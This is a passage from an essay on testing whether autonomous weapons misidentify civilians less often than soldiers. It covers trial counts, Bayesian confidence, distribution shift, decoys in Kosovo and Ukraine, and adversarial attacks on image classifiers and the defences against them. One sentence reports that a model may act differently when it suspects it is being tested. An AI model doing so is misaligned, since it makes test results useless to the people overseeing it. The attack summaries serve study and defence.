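Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, objected in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* that the aim should be to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than a human, not that it is better. He points out that society licenses teenagers after a very basic test and takes the licence away if they prove dangerous. Developers could likewise release cars in stages, watch the accident rate, and withdraw them if it looks too high. Kalra and Paddock had themselves mentioned that a non-inferiority test, which allows the car to be worse by a small margin, might need fewer miles.

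Allowing a margin reduces the number of trials needed, but mostly when the machine is better than the soldiers. In the earlier example, soldiers wrongly attack 2 in every 100 civilian vehicles and the margin is half a percentage point. If the machine's true rate is also 2 in 100, each side still needs about 9,700 trials for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. If the machine's true rate is 1 in 100, about 800 each are enough.

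Staged release is harder to apply to weapons than to cars. It relies on someone noticing and reporting each accident, as police and insurers do on the roads. It also means that some of the evidence will come from the deaths of civilians who did not agree to take part.

### Counting what the assessor already knows

Laboratory tests, simulations and experience with earlier models give some reason for confidence in a weapon, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the results of trials. The usual difficulty is that the assessor has to state a probability for every possible error rate, which requires far more detail than the evidence supports. The assessor fills the gaps with guesses, and when the trials produce few or no errors, those guesses can determine the conclusion.

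*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 50% confident that this weapon's error rate is no higher than 0.1%." Many sets of beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the set least favourable to the claim under test and updates it with the trial results.

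Suppose the claim is that the error rate is no higher than 1%. If the trials produce no mistakes, the least favourable beliefs are simple. The assessor's 50% confidence all goes on an error rate of exactly 0.1%, the worst that the statement allows. The other 50% goes on a rate just above 1%, because among the weapons that fail the claim, this one is the most likely to get through the trials without a mistake. After 100 faultless trials, the calculation is:

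- A weapon with a 0.1% error rate had a 90.5% chance of this result (0.999^100).
- A weapon with a 1% error rate had a 36.6% chance of it (0.99^100).
- Confidence in the claim is therefore 90.5 ÷ (90.5 + 36.6), or about 71%.

Confidence reaches 95% after 326 faultless trials. In general, where θ is the assessor's starting confidence, ε is the error rate it refers to, and p is the rate in the claim:

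confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

An assessor who starts out 90% confident of parity needs only 83 faultless trials, one who starts at 10% needs 569, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The source of the starting figure therefore matters a great deal, and a manufacturer will prefer a high one.

In this example, relatively few trials would settle the disagreement. A run of 569 faultless trials would satisfy all of these assessors, and 834 would satisfy one who started at only 1%. But suppose the assessor who started at 90% also believes that no weapon of this kind can err less than once in 100,000 times. A single mistake would then raise the requirement from 83 trials to about 760, because under the least favourable beliefs a good weapon now hardly ever errs, so a mistake is strong evidence that the weapon is not a good one.

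Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question about road deaths. They supposed that a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Someone who starts out 90% confident that it has succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars are at least as safe as humans, compared with RAND's 275 million. Someone who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. So prior evidence can reduce the testing only if it is strong, and a sceptic may need more miles than RAND's formula gives. Zhao and colleagues think that confidence could come from simple safety systems that engineers can check by ordinary methods. A weapon might have a lock that stops it firing outside a set area, but a working lock is not evidence that the software can tell a truck from a gun.

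The method also covers a move to a new place or a new version of the software. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that it will be no less safe in a second city, it needs about 19 million more miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the assessor had strong evidence that the car met its safety target in the first city but has only a comparison between the two cities for the second. An army faces the same question when it moves a weapon from desert to farmland.

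*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. If the assessor knows only that one failure occurred, not its kind, the calculation can be far too optimistic. In one case, accounting for the kind of failure raised the number of further successes needed to restore confidence about 1,000-fold. A weapons tester should therefore record whether each error was a mistaken attack or a missed target, since a count of errors alone may make the weapon look better than it is.

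### Common errors and rare disasters

The numbers for aircraft and road deaths are so large because those events are very rare. Mistaking a civilian truck for a military one may not be rare. A tester can measure how often it happens without firing anything, by moving the sensor and its software past vehicles and recording what the weapon would have attacked. At an illustrative 50 trials a day, 299 trials take six days and 2,995 take two months. The 6,700 machine trials needed to tell 4% from 5% take about four and a half months. Three million trials, enough to support an error rate of 1 in a million, take 164 years.

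An arms programme could therefore afford to measure common recognition errors in a given setting. But nobody can show on a range that a weapon will attack a full school bus less than once in a million encounters, and nobody can measure how often soldiers would attack one either. It is a mistake to cite RAND's 275 million miles against a claim about ordinary vehicle recognition, or to treat a good score from a few thousand trials as evidence that disasters won't happen. A weapon with an error rate just under 0.1% would still mistakenly attack nearly 1,000 of every million civilian vehicles it encountered.

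Even with strong prior evidence, a very low error rate can take hundreds of thousands of trials to prove. Suppose the claimed rate is 1 in a million and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the true rate is no more than 1 in 10 million. Conservative Bayesian inference still requires about 830,000 trials without an error, or 5.7 million if the assessor starts out only 10% confident. A computer could simulate millions of encounters in a reasonable time, but the results would show only how the weapon performs in the simulation.

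Specialists in software reliability make a similar distinction. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure low and moderate reliability, up to about one failure in 10 million hours. They make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

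### What the figures assume

All these numbers depend on the assumption that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If the same truck drives past the same camera 299 times on one sunny afternoon, the result is closer to one trial than to 299. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that engineers had no method for converting reliability in one environment into reliability in another. Unusual conditions or deliberate enemy action can violate the assumption.

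The weapon also has to stay the same throughout the trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts road tests as evidence of reliability only for the software version tested. Templeton makes the related point that car developers will release new versions long before any one version has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Earlier tests still count for something because the new version resembles the old one, but how much they count is a matter of judgement.

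If an assessor doubts that trials are independent, more good results can lower their confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who suspects that successes come in streaks. As faultless trials accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first but then fell, eventually towards zero, because a very long faultless run began to look like a stretch of easy conditions rather than a sign of a good system.

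In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) agrees that it is normally wrong to assume that conditions stay the same. He still finds the calculations useful because they show what the evidence could support at best. A manufacturer that claims an error rate below 0.1% after 300 faultless trials has about a tenth of the evidence it needs, even on the most generous assumptions.

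## Rare cases and conditions the tests did not cover

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks every tractor that is towing a long irrigation pipe and makes no other mistakes. During winter trials, one civilian vehicle in 1,000 is such a tractor. The weapon's error rate is therefore 0.1%, well below a 1% limit, and a run of 299 trials has a 74% chance of including none of these tractors. In the planting season they make up one vehicle in 20, and the error rate rises to 5%, though nobody has changed the software or tried to deceive it.

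This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind a label shift, because the tractors look the same as before and only the mix of vehicles has changed. In a covariate shift, the inputs themselves change, as when a car designed for American roads drives in Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layouts are different.

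### Shortcuts in the training data

Image-recognition software is prone to such failures because of how it learns. Engineers collect labelled images, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels, using any feature that separates the classes. If all the tanks in the collection stand on grass and all the trucks on tarmac, the network may learn to classify the ground instead of the vehicle. Such a network passes when engineers test it on images held back from the same collection, because the tanks in those images are also on grass, but it misclassifies a truck on a field as a tank.

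*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this effect in synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground day or night and in any weather. The standard test, MSTAR, uses images of ten military vehicles, and networks now name the right one about 99% of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

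Shaya then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of images covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained the network on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on new images from a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What the network saw | Correct on familiar terrain | Correct on new terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
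| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On new terrain, the network did better without the background, so the background had become misleading. Removing it recovered only a small part of the lost performance, perhaps partly because the square Shaya kept around each vehicle still included some ground.

These figures do not measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. All 40 types are civilian, and confusing two models of truck is a much smaller error than mistaking a truck for a tank. A weapon that only had to separate tanks from cars might lose far less accuracy, but the 22.8% result still could not have been predicted from the 96.8% result.

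### New cameras, temperatures and clothes

A change of sensor can also make a detector less accurate. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) used film of the same drone flights from two infrared cameras. It scored detectors from 0 to 1 on a measure that rewards finding drones without false alarms. On film from the first camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690, while one trained on the second camera scored 0.459. On film from the second camera, the detector trained on the first scored 0.614, almost as high as the 0.625 of the detector trained on the second. A tester who tried only this second swap would have concluded that the cameras were interchangeable. The cameras also had different viewpoints, which may explain some of the loss.

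Infrared detectors depend on a difference in temperature between an object and its surroundings, which varies with the weather and the time of day. On a larger collection of footage, Lenhard and colleagues found that a detector missed 38% of drones in ordinary conditions and 65% when the drone was about as warm as its surroundings. It missed 12% over water and 68% over urban areas. It also sometimes marked letters in the camera's on-screen text as drones, which suggests that it had learned another shortcut.

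In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find vehicles in infrared drone images, taken mostly from 40 to 120 metres up. It scored 63.3 out of 100 on new images from the same collections, but 25.6 on a collection filmed from 5 to 20 metres. Part of that gap arises because the second collection is harder. The score rose to 52.3 only after the researchers collected about 1,000 real infrared images from the new setting and added them to the training data, so unfamiliarity accounts for about 27 of the 38 points lost.

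None of these experiments tested the recognition of people. A classifier trained on film of soldiers in summer uniform would have no examples of soldiers in winter coats, or of civilians in surplus army jackets. A careful tester might think of both cases and still never test a combination of conditions, such as a column of refugees in surplus jackets crossing snow at dusk.

The detectors also learned from fairly small public datasets. An army with more varied data should get better results, though how much better is uncertain. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) reports results on twelve benchmarks for a general-purpose radar network, but notes that these results don't yet show the network is robust to a change of sensor, resolution or date.

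### Listing the conditions

One remedy is to list the operating conditions, sample from all of them, and forbid use anywhere else, as developers of self-driving cars do with weather, types of road and speeds. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider this approach for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and use software tools. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they conclude that it could support a claim about a narrow role. However, it measures coverage only against the list, and they expect the conditions of war to be much harder to list than those of driving.

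A list of operating conditions can easily omit one that matters. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the image contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera adjusted it automatically, and the detector lost a drone that was still in plain view. Few testers would have listed automatic contrast adjustment as an operating condition.

Even the factors that testers have listed need to be sampled at close intervals. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Networks trained at a single angle got 83% to 89% right at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. With a 15-degree difference, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% depending on the angles involved, so a tester could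 not safely have estimated the result for one pair of angles from the result for another. The networks had only 230 training images per vehicle type, and more data might reduce these differences in accuracy.

Testers can run fewer trials if they cover every pair of conditions instead of every combination. In the earlier example of 120 combinations of target, terrain, weather and crew training, 20 well-chosen combinations include every pair. This cuts the number of faultless trials needed for a 1% limit to 5,980, a sixth of the original figure. But if a fault occurs in only one combination, there is a one in six chance that the 20 include it. The method assumes that faults depend on only a few conditions at once, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents.

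Another common method groups inputs that should produce the same behaviour and tests one from each group. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit, and the other is protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. Both moves fall in the group "reassign a unit", so a tester who tested only the harmless one would count the dangerous one as covered.

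Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have run. This is little help with a neural network, because nearly all of its code runs on every image. Testers can instead count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, or measure how far the test inputs differ from the training data. Richard and colleagues call such measures imperfect and hard to interpret. Nobody can convert "95% of neurons activated" into a rate of mistaken attacks. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warns more generally that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

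### Simulating what nobody can stage

Simulation can produce combinations of conditions that are too rare to wait for, or too costly or dangerous to stage. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, made six sets of simulated aerial images, each with different weather, so that researchers could measure how well detectors trained on one set work on a mixture. The US National Academies, in a report for the Air Force, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), called it "a certainty" that fielded models would meet conditions missing from their training data, and recommended investing in simulated data to prepare for them.

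To check a simulation, a tester needs real and simulated versions of the same scenes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a collection that pairs real radar images of ten vehicle types with carefully simulated copies. The tester runs the weapon's software on both versions and compares the mistakes. Equal error rates are not enough to show that the simulation is accurate, because the software might fail on different scenes in each version.

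Artificial images can look right and still be less useful for training than real ones. Eker and colleagues used image generators to turn colour photographs into artificial infrared images for training. At best, adding these images and greyscale copies of the photographs gave 60% to 70% of the improvement that came from adding real infrared images. A colour photograph doesn't show whether a vehicle's engine has been running, so the generator can't reliably show the engine's heat. One generator also sometimes moved the vehicles slightly, so the labels were in the wrong places and the detector performed worse than with no extra images.

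The larger limit is that testers can check a simulation only against real images, which don't exist for the situations where simulation is most useful. A simulation also contains only what someone thought to include, so even a million simulated encounters won't show a tractor towing irrigation pipes if nobody thought of it.

### Detecting the unfamiliar and holding fire

The weapon could instead carry a second program that measures how much each input differs from the training data, and hold fire when the difference is large. This should catch a camera fault or a strange landscape. It would not catch a tank in a museum yard, which looks like the tanks in the training data. It might also miss a change in the mix of vehicles, since each vehicle could look ordinary on its own.

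The classifier's own confidence scores are not a reliable sign of when it is wrong. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks 20 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles, and 15 of those mistakes have low confidence scores. If the weapon held fire below a set score, it could avoid those 15 and wrongly attack only five. On new terrain, the mistakes may have high scores, and the same rule might prevent hardly any. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a family of methods for estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to overestimate that accuracy after a distribution shift.

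Shaya shows how such errors can arise. A network was trained on images of 30 vehicle types from two angles, 45 degrees apart, and of another ten types from only the first angle. It correctly identified the ten types in 9% of their images from the second angle, compared with 22% when the training included no images from that angle. It classified 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned to associate the second angle with those types. It had to assign every image to one of the 40 types, with no option for "unknown".

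Shaya suggests passing a radar image to a human analyst when its viewing angle is too far from the nearest training angle for a candidate vehicle. One advantage is that the rule doesn't rely on the network's confidence, because the radar's operators always know the angle. However, a similar rule cannot be used for a condition that nobody measures. An autonomous weapon also has no analyst to review the image, so it would have to hold fire.

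Holding fire spares civilians but means more missed targets, which is most dangerous when a gun is defending a ship. A fair comparison with soldiers would let them hold fire too, and would report how often the weapon and the soldiers each did so.

### When the software changes

Retraining a network on new images changes numbers throughout the network, so it can also alter decisions about unrelated scenes. The National Academies therefore advised testing each retrained model under both the old conditions and the new ones.

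The report's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video. In 2019–20, an update to one of its models scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. The team had to decide whether the model or the tests were at fault, and it delayed the update even though users needed it immediately. According to the National Academies, the supplier had lost several key data scientists, and their replacements had not tested the new version enough. The team caught the problem because it ran its own tests on images that suppliers had never seen.

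Replacing the model is riskier, because two models with the same test score can perform differently in other conditions. Shaya compared two networks that both scored 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicles removed from the images, one scored 73% and the other 79%. On new terrain they scored 22.8% and 16.8%, but their order was reversed in an earlier benchmark that used different training settings. So even retraining the same design can change how well it performs in new conditions.

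After an update, testers can still use some of the evidence from the old version by running both versions on recorded scenes. Suppose the old version's error rate is below 1%, and the new one makes the same decisions in 2,995 independent scenes. The versions then differ in fewer than 0.1% of such scenes, so the new error rate is below 1.1%. If testers are 95% confident in both the 1% and 0.1% limits, they can be at least 90% confident in the 1.1% limit. They need to label only the scenes where the versions disagree. But an update usually aims to change some decisions, and the recordings cover only conditions that the army has already met.

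Some systems change without an update. An agent that keeps a memory of earlier work may behave differently from the one that passed the tests, though its version number is the same and nothing prompts a retest. Richard and colleagues discuss remedies including running a frozen copy of the agent on a sample of live inputs to see whether the two have diverged, and retesting when behaviour changes too much. They say researchers have yet to determine how much change should trigger a retest.

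A general-purpose model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use, which makes test results a weaker guide to its behavior in use. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models.

### Soldiers in unfamiliar conditions

Soldiers also meet conditions they weren't trained for. The experiments above tested only machines, so they don't show that people would have done better. An analyst who had seen a truck only from a low angle might also misidentify it from a steep one. Soldiers know what trucks and tractors are for, which should help them recognize one in an unfamiliar view, but the *Vincennes* case suggests that people can also misread something unfamiliar as what they expected to see.

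A useful comparison would test the weapon and human soldiers in the same unfamiliar conditions. An independent group would choose those conditions after the developers had frozen the software and the soldiers had finished training, and would keep them secret from both groups. The tester would then compare error rates in those conditions rather than how much each side's performance had dropped, because a machine that drops from 99% correct decisions to 95% still does better than soldiers who stay at 90%.

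The number of different surprises matters as well as the number of trials in each. If the machine did no worse than the soldiers in all 59 surprises tested, the faultless-run formula would give 95% confidence that it does worse in fewer than 5% of surprises of that kind. Each surprise could need hundreds or thousands of trials to establish whether the machine or the soldiers did better. The surprises would also have to be a random sample of those that occur in war, which no planner can draw. Testers could come closer by training the software only on recordings made before a certain date and testing it on recordings of later campaigns, provided someone had established what the targets in the recordings really were.

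The comparison should also record whether the same error occurs many times at once. Every copy of a weapon's software has the same flaws, so a thousand weapons could all attack the same kind of tractor in the same week. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together, in ways that tests of a single system cannot reveal. Soldiers' mistakes are probably more varied, though a bad briefing can mislead a whole unit.

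## Decoys, camouflage and spoofing

A tractor towing an irrigation pipe can fool a weapon by accident. But if an enemy learns that the weapon ignores trucks with pipes on their roofs, it can put pipes on all its trucks. Armies use camouflage to hide equipment, decoys to imitate it, and spoofing to feed sensors false signals, such as a transmission that imitates a radar. They can choose among these methods after the weapon has been tested, and keep using the ones that work.

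### An opponent who looks for mistakes

Unlike rain, an enemy's tricks become more frequent when a weapon handles them badly, because the enemy repeats them. Past trials are then no longer the random sample of future encounters that the formula for faultless runs requires.

Suppose a weapon errs in 1% of ordinary encounters, and in 40% of those where the enemy uses a deception that works. If 5% of encounters involve the deception, the true error rate is:

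0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

A tester who has never seen the deception will measure about 1% however many trials they run, and running more will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

The comparison with soldiers can also flip. Imagine soldiers who err in 2% of ordinary encounters and 10% of those with the same deception.

| Encounters with the deception | Machine's error rate | Soldiers' error rate |
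|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| 3.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 3.6% |

The machine is better than the soldiers if the deception appears in fewer than about one encounter in 31, and worse if it appears more often. The enemy decides how often it appears. For known deceptions, a tester can report the error rate with and without each one, so that a commander can calculate the overall error rate for any mix of them. The tester can't do this for a deception that nobody on the tester's side has thought of.

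### Hiding, wasting and provoking

Deception can be meant to hide a real target, to make the other side waste munitions on a fake one, or to provoke an attack on civilians or friendly troops. Hiding causes missed targets. A shot at a fake rocket launcher costs money but may hurt nobody. Provocation causes the mistaken attacks that the performance objection mainly concerns. If a tester added all these errors together, a missile fired at a plywood launcher would count the same as one fired at a bus.

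Hiding can still endanger civilians indirectly. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, recalls flying American A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999. He watched Serbian troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack, and drive from village to village to expel the inhabitants. A commander whose autonomous weapon kept failing to recognize such troops might lower the minimum score required for it to fire, and it would then attack more families in cars.

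In a June letter to the Pentagon, US senator Ruben Gallego asked whether it had assessed the risk that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The adversary's motive would be that the host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego cited no case in which anyone had tried this. The technical possibility is less speculative. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* notes that deception can make a targeting system mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

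### Kosovo, 1999

The best-documented use of decoys against air power involved human pilots. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, and Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their armour and set out decoys. According to Haun, US military leaders claimed in the last days of the war that half of the 300 Serbian tanks in Kosovo had been destroyed. NATO's commander soon cut the figure to 110 and, after an investigation, to 93 tanks hit.

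NATO's investigators examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the breakdown:

| Investigators' conclusion | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on the site | 26 |
| Hit confirmed from other sources | 67 |
| Same hit reported more than once | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
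| Decoy | 9 |

Known decoys account for 5% of the reports. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 38%. The true share could be even higher, because a strike could be confirmed by the crew's report and one other source, such as cockpit video, and a good decoy might look real on video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), written by a former consultant on the Air Force's analysis of the war, reports 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes on mobile targets of every kind.

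Others thought the true number of hits was far lower. The Serbian commander admitted losing 13 tanks. According to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000), a leaked report listed only 58 accurate strikes, against the 744 NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) replies that the team behind the leaked report was studying whatever equipment remained. The team reached some sites three months after the strikes, by which time the Serbs could have towed away anything worth repairing.

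*Disjointed War*, a RAND history of the campaign, gives reasons to doubt that wrecked tanks were towed away. The team found no drag marks, and Yugoslavia had few vehicles that could move a wrecked tank (*True Blue* says about a hundred). Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed its tank holdings falling by only nine, from 1,025 to 1,016. But the team had found the wrecks of 14 tanks, so the declarations can't settle the matter. NATO probably destroyed few tanks outright, but the number it damaged is unknown.

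Two hundred people, working for nine weeks with satellite images and cockpit video, could not determine what had happened in a third of the reported tank strikes. We also can't calculate from the figures how often decoys fooled the pilots, because nobody counted the decoys that pilots recognised and left alone. Some pilots bombed likely decoys on purpose because, as Haun explains, when bombs are plentiful and targets rare, it is better to waste a few bombs than to let a real tank escape. An autonomous weapon set to fire at low confidence would follow the same policy, and its strikes on decoys would reflect that setting as much as its ability to tell decoys from real tanks.

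### Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys heavily. In 2022, wooden copies of HIMARS, an American mobile rocket launcher, drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks, according to a Ukrainian official cited by the *Washington Post* (via The Kyiv Independent, 2022). An American diplomat said Russia claimed to have knocked out more launchers than Ukraine had received. Army Recognition reports that, by the Pentagon's count, all 16 still worked.

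Russian officials also claimed to have destroyed as many as ten Patriot air-defence systems by the end of 2025, though Ukraine had received only seven batteries by that October, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. Ukraine's decoy Patriots, made of painted wood and scrap parts, don't need to be very good, because Russian reconnaissance drones send back low-resolution video. After a strike, Ukrainian crews tend the wreckage as if it were real, which makes the Russians more confident that they hit a Patriot. The deception also corrupts the ground truth, because anyone who later used the Russian strike videos to score a weapon's accuracy would count hits on decoys as correct.

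Russia mixes decoys into its air raids. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counts 5,131 drones launched that month, about 40% of them decoys. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that the decoys carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make a foam drone resemble an armed one. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. The tactics keep changing. On 2 December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described conspicuous dummy weapons placed near well-hidden real ones.

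These decoys fooled people, either directly or through the sensors they were reading. A newer kind of deception seems to be aimed at software. Around the start of June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with zebra stripes and black-and-white swirls. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint makes a truck look unlike anything in the classifier's training images. Russia had earlier laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A US military technologist quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

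How well the stripes work is unknown. They may not affect infrared cameras, and they make a truck easier for people to spot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Ukraine's defence-innovation agency insists that a human authorises every strike, so even a count of striped trucks hit and missed would measure the combined performance of people and software. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, saw a fake radio call deceive Russian soldiers, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

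The War Zone points out that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This would be risky, because if the software treats stripes as proof that a truck is military, anyone could provoke an attack on a civilian truck by painting stripes on it.

### A cardboard box and a stop sign

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a robot to detect people, using a team of US Marines as subjects. The story, reported by Business Insider, comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. The Marines then parked the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to reach and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they approached, and one dressed as a tree. The robot detected none of the eight, according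 to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

The eight attempts were not independent, since the Marines planned them together and some shared a trick. If they had been, they would show with 95% confidence that such tricks worked more than 68% of the time. Nobody tested a human sentry in the robot's place, though one would very likely have noticed giggling from inside a box. The story is still useful because the Marines had no technical training in attacking the software. They had watched it for a week and guessed what it detected.

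Researchers who can examine the software do this more systematically by producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Detectors, which have to find an object in a scene before naming it, are also vulnerable. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a printed patch for a person to hold. When they pasted it digitally onto photographs, a common detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before.

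In both experiments the researchers knew exactly how the model worked, and neither model belonged to a weapon. According to DARPA, researchers usually test such attacks with far more control than a battlefield would allow, and nobody has demonstrated them in operations. The success rates show that a determined attacker can find severe weaknesses, but they don't provide the 40% that a tester would need for the calculation above.

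### What a proof of robustness covers

For some models, engineers can prove that changing an image by up to a certain small amount will not alter the model's answer. This guarantee, called certified robustness, is attractive because it includes changes that nobody has thought of.

One widely used method, randomized smoothing, works by voting. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has strength σ and the winning answer gets at least a share p of the votes, where p is more than half, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than:

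r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so a more one-sided vote gives a larger r. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the votes agree, r is 0.64.

Engineers usually measure an alteration by squaring the change in every colour value of every pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the alteration measures √3, or 1.73. That is already too large for a guarantee that covers alterations up to 0.64, and zebra stripes on a truck are a far larger change. The guarantee does cover a faint change spread over the whole picture, of less than half a brightness step out of 255 in an image with 150,000 colour values.

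The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, and many images don't get one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of the images in a standard test, for alterations of size up to 0.5. Other methods cover any change inside a patch of limited size, which is closer to a sticker, but they don't cover repainting the entire vehicle.

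Even a large guarantee would not help against decoys, because it proves only that the software's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong from the start. If the software mistakes a plywood launcher for a real one, the guarantee means only that small changes to the plywood won't correct the mistake.

### Defences that failed

Most defences come without proof that they work. Their designers show that known attacks fail against them, but an attacker who studies the defence can then design a new attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked largely by obscuring the information that attackers use to find damaging changes. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past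 thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Those defences had passed their designers' tests. A test against known attacks shows only that the error rate under attack is at least as high as the worst result so far, but verifying parity with humans requires an upper limit on that rate.

DARPA started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences were built for specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). One product was Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, vary the scenario and check that the results are repeatable. DARPA (2021) also described a software library of attacks and defences that the programme was helping to develop. In 2024 the agency handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office, according to *DARPA transitions new technology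 to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024). Tools like these make it much easier for an outsider to repeat a manufacturer's test, but results against known attacks don't put a limit on how badly a system could perform against unknown ones.

A later programme, SABER, deals with systems already in service. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess them for such vulnerabilities. DARPA says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. According to AFCEA, the plan was to prepare for four months and then spend nine months on four exercises, with repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles.

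### People are fooled too

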